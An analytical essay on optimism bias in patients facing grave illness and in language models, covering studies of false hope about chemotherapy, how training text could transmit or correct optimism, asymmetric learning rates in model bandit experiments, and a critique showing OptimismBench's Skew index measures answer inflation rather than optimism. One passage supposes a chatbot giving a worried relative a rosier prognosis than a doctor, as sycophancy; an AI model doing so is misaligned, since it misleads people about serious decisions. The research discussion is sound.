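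*Patients' Expectations about Effects of Chemotherapy for Advanced Cancer* (Weeks, Catalano and colleagues, 2012) is probably the best-known evidence of false hope in grave illness. Interviewers telephoned 1,193 American patients, or in some cases their relatives, four to seven months after the patients were diagnosed with lung or colorectal cancer that had already spread. All the patients had chosen chemotherapy, which can extend life by weeks or months in such cases but doesn't cure the cancer. The interviewers asked how likely the patients had thought a cure was after talking with their doctors. Only "not at all likely" counted as accurate, and 69% of those with lung cancer and 81% of those with colorectal cancer answered otherwise.

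Those percentages include people who answered "a little likely" or "don't know" or refused to answer. The accurate answer was also the lowest option, so the floor problem applies here too, and careless or confused patients would have looked optimistic.

Smaller studies have produced very different figures. In *Patients and family caregivers report high treatment expectations during palliative chemotherapy*, only 9 patients (21%) and 13 family caregivers (36%) expected a cure at the first treatment. Relatives may be more hopeful than patients, though the numbers are tiny. *Expectations and perception of cancer treatment goals in previously untreated patients* reports that 26 of 30 incurable patients moderately or strongly believed that treatment would cure them. These patients were too hopeful, but patients with curable cancer in the same study rated their chances higher, so the answers still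 partly reflected how ill the patients were.

Doctors may contribute to these beliefs. Weeks and colleagues found that patients who rated their doctors' communication highly were more likely to answer inaccurately. Among lung cancer patients, 74% of those who gave their doctors a perfect score answered inaccurately, compared with 61% of those who gave a score below 80. The researchers suggest that patients see more optimistic doctors as better communicators. They also cite an observational study of "collusion", in which doctor and patient pass quickly over the prognosis and turn to the treatment schedule. Discussing the schedule then encourages false hope without anyone saying anything untrue. Weeks and colleagues had no recordings of the consultations, so they couldn't tell how many patients had denied bad news and how many had never clearly heard it.

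The results fit poorly with the strict version of optimal expectations, under which no one can believe in a cure that is impossible. Defenders of the model could reply that the patients didn't know a cure was impossible, but then at least part of their error comes from a lack of information rather than a desire for comfort.

### Heart failure patients who guessed how long they would live

Questions about length of life partly avoid the floor problem, because a patient can guess too low as well as too high. Cascino, Herron and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding of Prognosis and Estimation of Mortality in Ambulatory Patients*, studied 296 Americans with serious heart failure. The patients guessed how much longer they would live without a transplant or a mechanical heart pump, and the researchers divided each guess by a standard survival model's estimate.

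A third of the patients (33%) guessed at least one and a half times the survival model's estimate, and 29% guessed less than half of it. The median ratio of guess to estimate was 1.0, and the median guess of 7.0 years was below the median estimate of 8.2. The cutoffs make optimism easier to find than pessimism, because guessing half the estimate is as large a proportional error as guessing double, but patients counted as optimistic at only one and a half times. The typical patient is probably still somewhat too hopeful, because the survival model tends to overestimate how long patients live.

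Patients' guesses had little to do with their prognosis. The correlation was 0.18, so the model's estimates explained about 3% of the variation in what patients said. Guesses that ignore the prognosis will be too high for the sickest patients and too low for the healthiest, and Cascino and colleagues found that pattern. They calculated that a patient with a low score on a separate risk scale had a 13.5% chance of overestimating by half or more, compared with 58.9% for a patient with a high score. Either denial or ignorance would explain this. Patients who felt well gave longer estimates relative to the model, which suggests that many were relying on their symptoms. Depression affected 45% of the patients who guessed far too low, compared with 13% of those who guessed far too high.

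The optimistic patients were more likely to die within two years (20%, against 12% of those whose guesses were roughly right and 9% of the pessimists). Cascino and colleagues had expected overconfident patients to put off treatment, but these patients received heart pumps and transplants about as often as the pessimists. The guesses alone didn't predict death. The ratio of a patient's guess to the survival model's estimate did, probably in large part because patients with low estimates tend both to look optimistic and to die sooner.

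### Accurate patients, gloomy patients and hopeful talk

Many people in grave situations know that the outlook is bad. The patients with advanced colorectal and breast cancer interviewed for *The Facilitating Role of Chemotherapy in the Palliative Phase of Cancer* understood that their chemotherapy would not cure them. They seemed to use it to cope with the fear of death, and some found the breaks between treatments more stressful than the treatments. In *Qualitative study of patients' decision-making when accepting second-line treatment*, some patients talked freely about dying and even euthanasia, as long as another round of chemotherapy remained possible.

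Someone can accept a treatment with a tiny chance of success because they value that chance highly, so these patients' decisions alone don't show that they expected to recover. A review cited in *The effect on survival of continuing chemotherapy to near death* found that patients would choose chemotherapy near death for much smaller expected benefits than health professionals would. That is a difference in what people value, and it requires no error about the odds. However, the same paper cites research linking aggressive treatment near death to distress, more time in intensive care and less hospice care, so a false belief is rarely harmless, even when "nothing can be done".

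Some patients are too pessimistic. *A systematic review of the impact of stigma and nihilism* describes two interview studies in which lung cancer patients may have delayed seeking help because they thought nothing could be done, and a third in which some refused treatment because they believed it was futile. The review found no studies that measured how common this pessimism is. It may be hard to detect in surveys like that of Weeks and colleagues, which included only people who had chosen chemotherapy and so left out anyone who had given up on treatment.

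People who sound hopeful also may not believe what they say. A father who tells his children "I'm going to beat this" is comforting them, and perhaps himself, and may plan for his death with his lawyer the same afternoon. Weeks and colleagues accept that some patients may have sounded more optimistic than they felt, even though the interviewers promised not to share the answers with the patients' doctors. They suspect that a skilled and sympathetic interviewer who asked further questions could have drawn out more awareness of the prognosis.

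### What reaches the written record

Much of the bias in these studies never reaches the text that language models learn from. People don't write about misjudging the tilt of a patch, and someone who puts their risk of Huntington's at zero has little reason to post the number online. People who face the truth probably leave more text. CNN (2016) noted that a radio program and an HBO documentary had dramatized people taking the Huntington's test, although only 7 to 10% of people who know they are at risk ever take it.

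False hope appears in news reports, but usually with a correction. Dana-Farber Cancer Institute's *Advanced cancer patients overoptimistic about chemotherapy's ability to cure, study finds* gives the figures from Weeks and colleagues and explains that chemotherapy doesn't cure these cancers. Gordon's (2012) *Many terminal cancer patients put false hope in chemo, study finds* does the same in slightly softer wording. A model trained on such articles would see the false belief and its correction in the same paragraph. But the articles exaggerate the error. The researchers wrote that patients "did not report understanding" that a cure was not at all likely. The institute changed this to "did not understand", and Gordon wrote that the patients "thought chemo could cure their disease", which wrongly includes those who refused to answer or said they didn't know.

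Omission may matter more. Weeks and colleagues write that most public websites for patients don't clearly explain that such treatment isn't curative. Pages like these can describe doses, side effects and the next appointment in detail but leave out the odds, much as the doctors and patients did in the study of collusion. A model trained on them could learn to go straight from a diagnosis to treatment options, even if none of the pages gave a false probability.

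Patients and relatives also write in their own words on forums, on blogs and in messages of support. This is the training text most likely to contain hopeful statements that nobody corrects, but it seldom shows whether the writer believes them. "She's going to pull through" can be denial, encouragement, a prayer or an accurate forecast, and the model is trained on the same words in every case.

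## How training on text could pass on human optimism or correct it

Training rewards a model for predicting what people wrote, even if it proved too optimistic. Examples include a relative's hopes for a patient, a founder's sales forecast, and a minister's opening date for a railway. Later events affect training only if somebody wrote about them. This is the main reason to expect models to inherit human optimism, but they may not, mainly because people write a great deal about how things turned out.

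### What a model learns from many forecasters

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, worked out what imitation produces under ideal conditions. Suppose *k* people answer a question, and person *i* gives the answer *y* with probability *fᵢ(y)*. A model with unlimited data and a perfect fit learns the average:

model(y) = (1/k) × Σ fᵢ(y)

At temperature 1, this model can't do better than its best source. At a temperature near 0 it sometimes can, because always picking the most common answer amounts to a majority vote. Zhang and colleagues tested this with online chess games. They trained one model on players rated 1,000 or below and another on players rated 1,300 or below, and at a temperature of 0.001 both played at a rating of about 1,500.

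Combining many people's predictions only removes errors that differ from person to person. Suppose a certain kind of venture succeeds 30% of the time, and founders put the chance at 60% on average. Their individual differences cancel out, but the average stays 30 points too high however many founders the training text includes. Choosing the majority answer can make a shared bias worse. If 60 of 100 relatives write that a patient will recover and 40 write that she won't, a model at temperature 1 predicts recovery 60% of the time, but near temperature 0 it predicts recovery every time.

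Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, show how well voting works when errors are independent. They created 100 simulated writers, each of whom knew 20% of a set of invented facts and made random mistakes about the rest. A model trained on their writing got more than 80% of the facts right at temperature 0, but only about 20% at temperature 1. The researchers caution that real non-experts often share misconceptions. Optimism bias would be one of these, since most people err in the same direction.

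This argument shows how a model could inherit a bias, but not that the bias would stay the same size. Sun and colleagues knew of no formal result on how a language model reasons after training on biased writing. They cite theoretical work in which biased data about a group made an algorithm less biased toward that group. Their own results also don't look like simple copying, because the models were far more overconfident than the people, who gave themselves a 50:50 chance of being right in nearly 35% of their answers. But participants in an experiment have to answer every question, while people online can stay silent when they don't know. People's online writing may therefore express more confidence than they usually have.

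### Cheerful words and missing failures

Human language has a positive tilt. Dodds, Clark and colleagues (2014), in *Human language reveals a universal positivity bias*, studied 24 collections of text in 10 languages, including books, news, social media, film subtitles and song lyrics. They took the 5,000 to 10,000 most common words from each and paid native speakers to rate how the words made them feel, from 1 (saddest) to 9 (happiest). Across about five million ratings, the median was above the neutral score of 5 in every collection. The tilt was about as strong among the rarer words as among the most common ones. Kloumann, Danforth and colleagues (2011), in *Positivity of the English language*, had found the same tilt in more than 10,000 common English words.

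This is good evidence that people use a cheerful vocabulary, but weak evidence that they make cheerful forecasts. The participants rated each word alone, so "there is no hope of recovery" would count as having two pleasant nouns despite its bleak meaning. People can also write "love" more often than "hate" without overestimating any probability. Dodds and colleagues say that their finding doesn't make every text positive, and point out that *Moby Dick* ends negatively. The preference for positive words might affect how a base model finishes a sentence about a patient, but it is much less clear that it would raise the model's estimate of the patient's chance of recovery.

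A more plausible source of optimism is that people who succeed write more than people who fail. Suppose 2 of every 100 patients recover and the rest die. If each survivor writes ten posts and each bereaved family writes one, there will be 20 posts about recovery and 98 about death. A model that estimated the recovery rate by counting posts would put it at 17% instead of 2%, even though every post is true and no writer was too hopeful. Business writing probably has the same problem, since successful founders give interviews for decades and failed companies take down their websites.

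Selective reporting can also make the world look worse than it is, because newspapers cover plane crashes but not the thousands of safe landings. Researchers call this tendency to write about unusual things reporting bias. *Instructed to Bias* (2023), a paper on cognitive biases in language models, cites a study by Shwartz and Choi in which models favored infrequent actions over more common ones. If models also treat outcomes this way, they will overestimate the chances of both rare recoveries and rare deaths, and a researcher who studied only dying patients would mistake this for optimism.

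### Text that corrects optimism

Training text also includes survival tables, bankruptcy statistics, accident reports, audits of late railway projects, psychology papers on optimism bias and a lot of advice against trusting one's own plans. A model could learn from these sources both that founders put their chance of success at 60% and that 30% of them succeed.

Abreu and colleagues describe how a model can come to favor the writers who know the answer. For two writers, *a* and *b*, their condition is

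average of (accuracy of a − accuracy of b) × (share of text from a − share of text from b) > 0

where the average runs over all the questions in the test. In words, whoever knows more about a question has to write more about it. In their experiments, each simulated writer knew only 1% or 10% of the facts. The model could still reach high accuracy if there were enough writers and they mostly kept to what they knew.

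The condition probably holds for cancer survival rates, because doctors and statisticians write much of the text that reports them. It probably fails for a new company. The founder writes the most about it and may know the product best, but also has the strongest reason to exaggerate the company's chances.

There is some evidence that larger and newer models make fewer human errors of judgment. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, gave models ten questions that psychologists have used to expose mistaken beliefs in people. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro got two right, the newer but small Gemini 1.5 Flash got five, and the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro got all ten. On questions about preferences, such as whether to gamble or take a sure sum, larger and newer models gave more human answers. The researchers suggest that more data and computing power help models learn statistical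 truths, while RLHF makes their preferences more human, but they didn't test either idea.

The ten questions came from published research, so a model might have memorized the answers. Memorization is less likely in another task, in which models saw a series of numbers and forecast the next ones. Smaller models, like people, expected the series to be more persistent than it was, while larger models were close to correct. These results make it less likely that models must repeat the errors of their sources, though extrapolating too far from recent numbers is a different error from expecting good news.

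In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tested which stage of training produces a model's biases. They trained two base models on each of two sets of example instructions and answers, running each combination three times, and measured 32 biases on a scale from −1 to 1. Models that shared a base model had more similar biases than models that shared instruction data, so the researchers concluded that biases come mainly from text prediction.

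This seems to support inheritance, but the models showed almost no optimism bias. The average optimism score was 0.01 or 0.02 in all four combinations. The average score for the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate the time or cost of one's own task, was between 0.00 and 0.04. By contrast, the framing effect, in which the wording of a choice changes the answer, averaged about 0.5 in the two combinations built on one of the base models.

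However, the optimism test was poorly suited to this purpose. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) introduced the test, in which a model rates how likely a situation is for some unspecified person and then for itself. This is Weinstein's comparison, with a chatbot in place of a student. A model that overestimated everyone's chances equally would score zero. The result is therefore evidence against models rating their own chances as better than other people's, but it is little evidence about whether they would be too hopeful about a patient.

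### One venture in two kinds of text

A model may have learned both the hopeful forecast and the disappointing record, and its answer then depends on which one the question brings out. Suppose that before a restaurant opens, its owners and local newspapers give it a 60% chance of lasting five years. Suppose also that later records show 30% of such restaurants last that long, and that the training text contains three forecasts for every record.

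To predict the next word, the model has to work out which kind of text it is continuing. If *w* is the probability that the question belongs to a forecast, its average answer at temperature 1 is

w × 60% + (1 − w) × 30%

The wording of the question changes *w*. If "we're so excited to be opening" is four times as common in forecasts as in records, it raises the odds that the text is a forecast from 3:1 to 12:1, so *w* is 92%. Wording typical of a bank's loan file might be ten times as common in records, which would lower the odds from 3:1 to 3:10 and make *w* 23%.

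| Wording of the question | w | Average answer at temperature 1 | Answer near temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excited owner | 92% | 57.7% | 60% |
| Neutral | 75% | 52.5% | 60% |
| Loan file | 23% | 36.9% | 30% |

The model has learned the correct figure in all three cases, but it comes close to using that figure only with the loan file. Near temperature 0, a small change in wording can double the answer. Questions about the future may also produce forecasts by default, because people usually write records in the past tense. An assistant that reasons before answering could do better than this simple predictor by working out how such restaurants usually fare. Cho and Koshiyama found that the optimistic lean disappears when a question states the base rate.

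The example also complicates the test for sycophancy. If a chatbot gives a worried daughter a higher figure than it gives a doctor, sycophancy could explain the gap, but so could writing style, since her message resembles a post on a family forum and the doctor's question resembles a case report. Changing the person who asks can't separate these explanations unless the style stays the same.

### Optimism from a learning rule

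A model might also become optimistic without copying anyone. *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters* (Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues, 2024) studied how a model learns from information in its prompt, which doesn't change the network. Claude 1.3, an early Anthropic model, played a game 50 times in which it visited four imaginary casinos with two slot machines each. Each machine paid 50 cents with a probability of either 25% or 75%. Before each of the 96 choices in each game, the prompt listed the machines Claude had already played and what they had paid.

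They then described Claude's choices with a standard learning rule from psychology:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (result − old estimate)

One learning rate is enough to describe choices if good and bad surprises count equally. Two rates fit Claude's choices better, with 0.87 after better-than-expected results and 0.10 after worse-than-expected ones. People who had played a similar game showed a smaller gap in the same direction.

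A gap like this leads to a belief that stays too high however long the learner plays. Let *V* be the learner's estimate of the chance of winning, *p* the true chance, and *a* and *b* the learning rates after good and bad surprises. A win counts as 1 and a loss as 0. A win happens with probability *p* and raises the estimate by *a*(1 − *V*), while a loss happens with probability 1 − *p* and lowers it by *bV*. The estimate comes to rest, on average, where the two balance:

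p × a × (1 − V) = (1 − p) × b × V

Solving for *V* gives the resting belief:

V = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

With *p* = 0.1, *a* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.1, the formula gives 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.09), or 25%. The learner ends up estimating a 10% chance as 25%, and more experience doesn't correct the error. When the two rates are equal, the formula gives *p*, the correct probability.

We can also write the formula in terms of odds:

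V / (1 − V) = (a/b) × p / (1 − p)

A learner with rate *a* after wins and rate *b* after losses multiplies the true odds of a win by *a*/*b*. The optimist in the discussion of the floor problem, who doubled the odds of every good outcome, is a learner whose *a* is twice *b*. Claude's fitted rates multiply the odds by 8.7, which would turn a 10% chance into 49% and a 2% chance into 15%. These figures are long-run averages, and the estimate varies widely around them. With *a* at 0.87, it jumps almost to certainty after each win and then slowly declines.

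When success is impossible (*p* is zero), the resting belief is also zero, so the rule slows the loss of hope but doesn't prevent it. Starting from 50%, a learner who responds to bad surprises at a rate of 0.1 still believes there is a 17% chance of success after ten failures in a row. At a rate of 0.3, that belief would be 1.4%.

Schubert and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train small neural networks to play slot machines, rewarding them for their winnings. These networks never saw human text, but they showed the same asymmetry, and they played better than both Claude and the human participants. A machine that pays 75% of the time still loses one play in four, so a player who hardly reacts to a loss will stay with a good machine. The researchers suggest that in games like these the asymmetry may be a sensible strategy rather than a bias.

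Human-like optimism in a language model therefore doesn't prove that the model copied it from humans. The experiment also doesn't prove that Claude acquired its asymmetry the way the small networks did, since Claude learned from text. Schubert and colleagues accept that another process could have produced the pattern. For example, a habit of repeating the last choice could look like indifference to losses.

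In *CogBench*, Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues (2024) ran nearly the same game with other language models, ten times each. All the well-known ones except Google's text-bison learned much more from good surprises than from bad ones. The models that showed this effect included a base version of Meta's Llama 2, so post-training isn't necessary for it.

### Where the asymmetry reverses or disappears

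In a second experiment, Schubert and colleagues also told Claude what the other machine would have paid. Claude still learned more from good results than from bad ones on the machine it had chosen, but it learned more from bad results on the other machine. This looks more like confirmation bias, a preference for evidence that the choice was right, than like optimism.

In a third experiment, some of the results came from plays by "someone else". Claude learned equally from good and bad results on those plays, but for its own choices, its learning rate was 0.35 for good results and 0.08 for bad ones. The small networks behaved the same way in both experiments, as had people in earlier studies.

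These conditions make the learning rule a poor explanation for an overly hopeful prognosis. The chatbot didn't choose the parent's illness, and the daughter's message doesn't list a series of wins and losses to learn from. The rule also doesn't describe text prediction, which penalizes a model equally for giving a low probability to "died" or to "recovered" when that is the next word. The rule is more relevant to a model that repeatedly tries to fix a program and has to judge whether the next attempt will work.

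When models follow a patient's progress, they can react more to bad news than to good, the opposite of optimism bias. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026) compared how far models' estimates of a patient's risk moved after good and bad news of matched strength. The estimates moved further after bad news than after good, by 4.8 percentage points when the evidence was subtle, 12.1 when it was moderate and 19.7 when it was strong. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for how much room each estimate had to rise or fall. With strong evidence, bad news had the larger proportional effect in 67% of comparisons and good news in 27%.

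Sharot and colleagues reported the opposite for people judging their own risks. The learning rule can't explain the difference, because a model that hasn't made a choice of its own should weigh good and bad news equally. Models may instead have learned from medical writing to give warning signs more weight, since missing a patient's decline is usually worse than missing an improvement.

Models don't always show confirmation bias either. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), models answered a question and then received advice that agreed or disagreed with them. When they couldn't see their first answer, they changed their confidence about 2.6 times as much as Bayes' theorem warranted after opposing advice, and 1.1 times as much after supporting advice. A model that sticks to its choice of slot machine may therefore still change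 its answer too easily when it receives opposing advice.

### What each explanation predicts

The explanations make different predictions about base models, post-trained models and different languages, although more than one of them may be true.

| Explanation | Base models | Post-trained models | Different languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models copy optimism that writers share | Too hopeful, especially when the prompt reads like a plan or a message of support | Too hopeful as well, unless post-training removes the bias | More hopeful in languages with more hopeful text |
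| Text over-reports unusual events | Too high for rare outcomes, whether good or bad | The same, but less so when the model looks for a base rate | Depends on what people report in each language |
| Records and base rates correct the forecasts | Roughly accurate where people document outcomes well | More accurate in larger models and when the question calls for statistics | Differences mainly where records are scarce |
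| Models learn more from good surprises | Too hopeful after a series of results from the model's own choices, with no lean otherwise | The same | No difference |

Dodds and colleagues found that Spanish vocabulary was the most positive and Chinese the least. If models copy optimism from text, and positive vocabulary is a fair guide to hopeful writing, they should be more optimistic in Spanish than in Chinese. But in Cho and Koshiyama's tests, language made little difference to whether models leaned optimistic or pessimistic. Base models leaned in both directions, and post-training often determined which way the finished assistant leaned.

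These results count against the simplest version of copying, in which every base model absorbs the same human optimism and passes it on. They don't rule out copying altogether, because positive vocabulary is a poor measure of hopeful forecasting, and Cho and Koshiyama's index compares a model's answers with each other, not with real outcomes.

The simulated writers used by Abreu and colleagues would allow a more direct test. Researchers could invent a few thousand ventures, have every writer overestimate each venture's chance of success by 30 percentage points, add a known number of accurate records and train a model on the result. By varying the number of records, they could measure how much factual text it takes to correct a shared error. This is impossible with internet text because nobody knows how optimistic its writers were.

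## Controlled tests of optimism in model probabilities

Several groups have used invented cases to look for optimism in language models. Researchers can change one detail of an invented case and keep everything else the same, whereas real cases differ from one another in many ways at once. Some groups ask about one case in two ways, and others change what the model, or a character it plays, has to gain or lose. Unlike forecasts of real events, answers about invented cases can't be checked against what happened.

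### How OptimismBench works

OptimismBench, which Cho and Koshiyama released in July 2026, is the most ambitious of these tests. One of its scenarios describes a student preparing for a final exam who has attended most classes and reviewed the material but still finds some topics unfamiliar. The model estimates the probability that the student passes. Separately, it reads the same description and estimates the probability that the student does not pass.

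There are 60 scenarios, ten each on study, business, everyday life, health habits, public policy and projects at work. The instructions ask for a whole number from 0 to 100 and tell the model to ignore whether the outcome would be good or bad. Cho and Koshiyama put each question to 16 models several times and combined the answers in an index:

Skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure))

A model that gives the student a 60% chance of passing and a 40% chance of not passing has a Skew of zero. If it answers 60% and 50%, its Skew is +10. Cho and Koshiyama call this optimistic because a 50% chance of not passing implies a 50% chance of passing, 10 points below the model's answer.

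Zhu and Griffiths had also checked whether a model's probabilities for an event and its opposite add up to 100%, as had Freedman and Toni (2025) in *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*. They reported how far the sums were from 100%, while Cho and Koshiyama also recorded whether the sums were above or below it.

| Model | Developer | Skew |
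|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-flash | Zhipu | +16.6 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | Meta | +13.1 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | OpenAI | +13.1 |
| Mistral Large | Mistral | +12.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | Alibaba | +11.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | +10.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | +10.0 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | Alibaba | +9.6 |
| Mistral Small | Mistral | +9.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | OpenAI | +6.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic | +6.1 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | Google | +5.1 |
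| GLM-4.5-Air | Zhipu | +5.0 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | Google | +4.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | −5.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | −7.7 |

Cho and Koshiyama conclude that fourteen of the models are optimistic and two are pessimistic. The scores themselves are reliable, since most have a margin of error of 2 or 3 points and their signs did not change with the instructions or the temperature. The choice of model explained 35% of the variation in Skew and the subject area only 4%, so Skew reflects a fairly stable tendency of each model.

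Cho and Koshiyama deliberately left out hopeless situations, keeping only scenarios for which a reasonable estimate would fall between 20% and 80%. The health questions ask whether someone will keep exercising or drink less soda, and none concerns a grave illness. So even if Skew measured optimism perfectly, these results wouldn't show how a model would estimate the chances of a patient who has a 2% chance of recovery.

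### Stated odds and one added sentence

As a control, Cho and Koshiyama wrote 15 questions that give the odds or make them easy to work out, such as the chance that an investor who funds 10% of applicants will fund a particular one. Every model gave the correct figure, and Skew fell to zero. The models can therefore give consistent probabilities for an event and its opposite when they have a number to start from. But this control can't show what causes Skew in the other questions, because a model that copies 10% from the question would score zero whether it was otherwise optimistic, pessimistic or inclined to give high probabilities to everything.

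They also added one sentence of good or bad news to some scenarios, such as that a founder had ten years of industry experience or had no experience of startups. Good news raised the estimates by 13 to 15 points, and bad news lowered them by 7 to 10. The difference between the good-news and bad-news estimates was 20.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 25.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Cho and Koshiyama call this swing "narrative susceptibility", but a good forecaster should also change an estimate after learning that a founder has ten years of experience. Without a correct answer to compare against, we can't tell whether a 20-point change is too large. The larger response to good news looks like the asymmetry in how people update their beliefs, but the good and bad sentences may not have been equally informative.

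*Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* describes a better-controlled experiment, which gave Qwen3-8B good and bad news of matched strength about intensive-care patients. Adding neutral information didn't change the model's estimates, and repeating old information moved them by less than one point on average, so the model was responding to the medical content rather than to the extra text. It reacted more strongly to bad news than to good, except when the evidence was subtle. In that case, it reacted slightly more to good news after the researchers adjusted for how far each estimate could still rise or fall.

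### What Skew measures

Cho and Koshiyama publish a pair of answers that GPT-5.4 gave about the exam student: a 72% chance of passing and a 20% chance of not passing. They enter both numbers into the formula as the model gave them:

72 − (100 − 20) = −8

GPT-5.4 rated the student more likely to pass than fail, and its second answer put the chance of failure 8 points lower than its first answer implied. Most people would call the second answer more hopeful, but by the paper's definition the pair is pessimistic.

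The paper's opening summary has the same problem. It describes a model that gives a startup a 70% chance of success and a 15% chance of failure, and presents the 15 points missing from the total as the kind of distortion the test detects. The Skew of that pair is −15, so the test would label the forecast strongly pessimistic even though it heavily favors success.

The reason is clearer when we remove the brackets:

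Skew = P(success) + P(failure) − 100

The formula adds the two answers, so every model's score would stay the same if we relabeled passing the exam as the bad outcome, whereas a measure of optimism should change sign.

Suppose a model has an underlying estimate *m* of the chance of success, which may be far too hopeful, and adds *a* points to whatever outcome the question mentions. Its answers are

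P(success) = m + a

P(failure) = (100 − m) + a

Adding them and subtracting 100 gives

Skew = 2a

The model's underlying estimate cancels out of the Skew. Suppose the true chance of passing is 50%. An optimistic model that answers 90% for passing and 10% for failing has a Skew of zero, and so does a pessimistic one that answers 10% and 90%. A model with no bias about the student's chances that adds 5 points to each answer has a Skew of +10. Acquiescence alone would therefore produce the positive scores that Cho and Koshiyama interpret as optimism.

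We can recover *m* from the same two answers by turning the failure estimate into a success estimate and taking the average:

m = [P(success) + 100 − P(failure)] / 2

Skew can detect one unusual kind of optimism, which raises a model's estimates of the chance of success without changing its estimates of the chance of failure, so the two sum to more than 100. If optimism only lowers the estimates for failure, the sum falls below 100 and the model looks pessimistic. Underestimating bad outcomes is half of the usual definition of optimism bias, and the half with better evidence in people.

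Cho and Koshiyama split Skew into two components, one for success and one for failure, each measuring the average distance of the answers from 50. They describe "classical optimism" as a positive success component and a negative failure component. The two offset each other when added, so this pattern pulls Skew toward zero.

### The same answers, averaged

Cho and Koshiyama published the components for six models, from a smaller run with five repetitions. We can use them to calculate each model's average answers and its averaged chance of success, *m*.

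| Model | P(success) | P(failure) | Skew | Averaged chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3 | 55.8 | +13.1 | 50.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2 | 55.5 | +9.7 | 49.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8 | 56.4 | +6.1 | 46.7 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8 | 51.2 | +5.0 | 51.3 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1 | 55.6 | +3.8 | 46.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4 | 48.9 | −7.7 | 47.3 |

GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 are 20.8 points apart in Skew but only 3.5 points apart in their averaged chance of success. Since Skew adds the shifts in two answers, the fair comparison with the 3.5-point gap is half the Skew gap, or 10.4 points.

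The order of the models changes too. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the only one of the six with a negative Skew, is slightly more hopeful than Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini Pro 3.1, which both count as optimistic. These gaps are about a point or less and could easily be due to chance. GPT-5.4-mini has the highest Skew because it gives high numbers to both outcomes. Cho and Koshiyama describe its answers as "joint inflation" rather than directional optimism, but still count it among the fourteen optimistic models.

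Averaging removes a tendency to give high numbers only if the tendency affects both questions equally. The averaged figure also can't show whether a model is too optimistic, because the people in the scenarios are invented and there is no real success rate to compare it with. All six models would be optimistic if 40% of such people succeeded in real life, and pessimistic if 60% did.

For the same reason, we can't accept Cho and Koshiyama's claim that Claude Sonnet 4.6 is accurate about risks but too pessimistic about opportunities. They treat 50% as the correct average answer. If the true success rate were 45%, the model's average estimate of 43.4% for success would be nearly right, and its 48.9% for failure would be about 6 points too low.

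### Languages, recommendations and risks

OptimismBench also compares 17 models in six languages. The average Skew was +6.5 in Korean, +6.7 in English, +7.4 in Chinese, +7.5 in Arabic, +8.0 in Spanish and +8.1 in Russian. The typical spread was 7.2 points between models and 1.5 between languages. Individual models could still vary a lot between languages. For example, Mistral Small scored +9.6 in English and +20.1 in Chinese.

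The Skew scores can't show whether models inherit the differences in cheerful vocabulary that Dodds and colleagues found between languages, although Cho and Koshiyama infer that they do not. If Spanish text made a model more optimistic, the model would give success a higher probability and failure a lower one, and Skew would barely change because the two shifts would offset each other. The comparison does show that a model's tendency to give probabilities that sum to more or less than 100 mostly carries over from one language to another.

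In a smaller experiment, Cho and Koshiyama applied the formula to advice. Seven models rated, from 0 to 100, how strongly they would recommend an action, such as approving a plan for bike lanes, and an alternative, such as further study. Six of the seven had negative scores, down to −69.6 for Llama 3.3-70B. Cho and Koshiyama interpret the negative scores as caution, but a score of −69.6 means only that the two ratings add up to about 30. A model that gave 15 to the bike lanes and 15 to further study would get about the same score without preferring the cautious option.

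When the models rated the significance of opportunities and risks, all seven had positive scores, the highest being +42.3. Cho and Koshiyama conclude that models consider opportunities more significant than risks. But a model that rated both at 71 would score +42, so the result may mean only that models rate most things as important. Comparing the two sets of ratings could show whether models rate opportunities higher, which the summed score can't show.

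### Sums above 100 with nothing to hope for

If Skew reflects optimism, it should disappear when neither outcome is good or bad. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) effectively ran this test, though for a different purpose. They gave two systems 160 short texts, each with three possible labels. In one set, each text paired two statements, and the labels recorded whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The systems estimated the probability that a given label was correct and, in a separate question, the probability that it was not.

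One of the systems was Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. When it wrote out its probabilities, as the models in OptimismBench do, the pairs added up to 105.4% on average. The other was Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, and its pairs averaged the same total. That is a Skew of +5.4 on questions with no good or bad outcome, slightly higher than the scores of Gemini Flash 3 and GLM-4.5-Air but only about half that of GPT-5.4. Nobody has given the 16 models a neutral version of the test.

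Li and colleagues also asked Qwen3.8-27B to answer "yes" or "no" instead of giving a number, and recorded the probability it gave to each word. The probabilities for a statement and its opposite now added up to only 73.6%, and in 196 of 480 pairs the model leaned toward "no" for both. Under Cho and Koshiyama's labels, the same model would be mildly optimistic when it writes a number and extremely pessimistic when it answers in one word.

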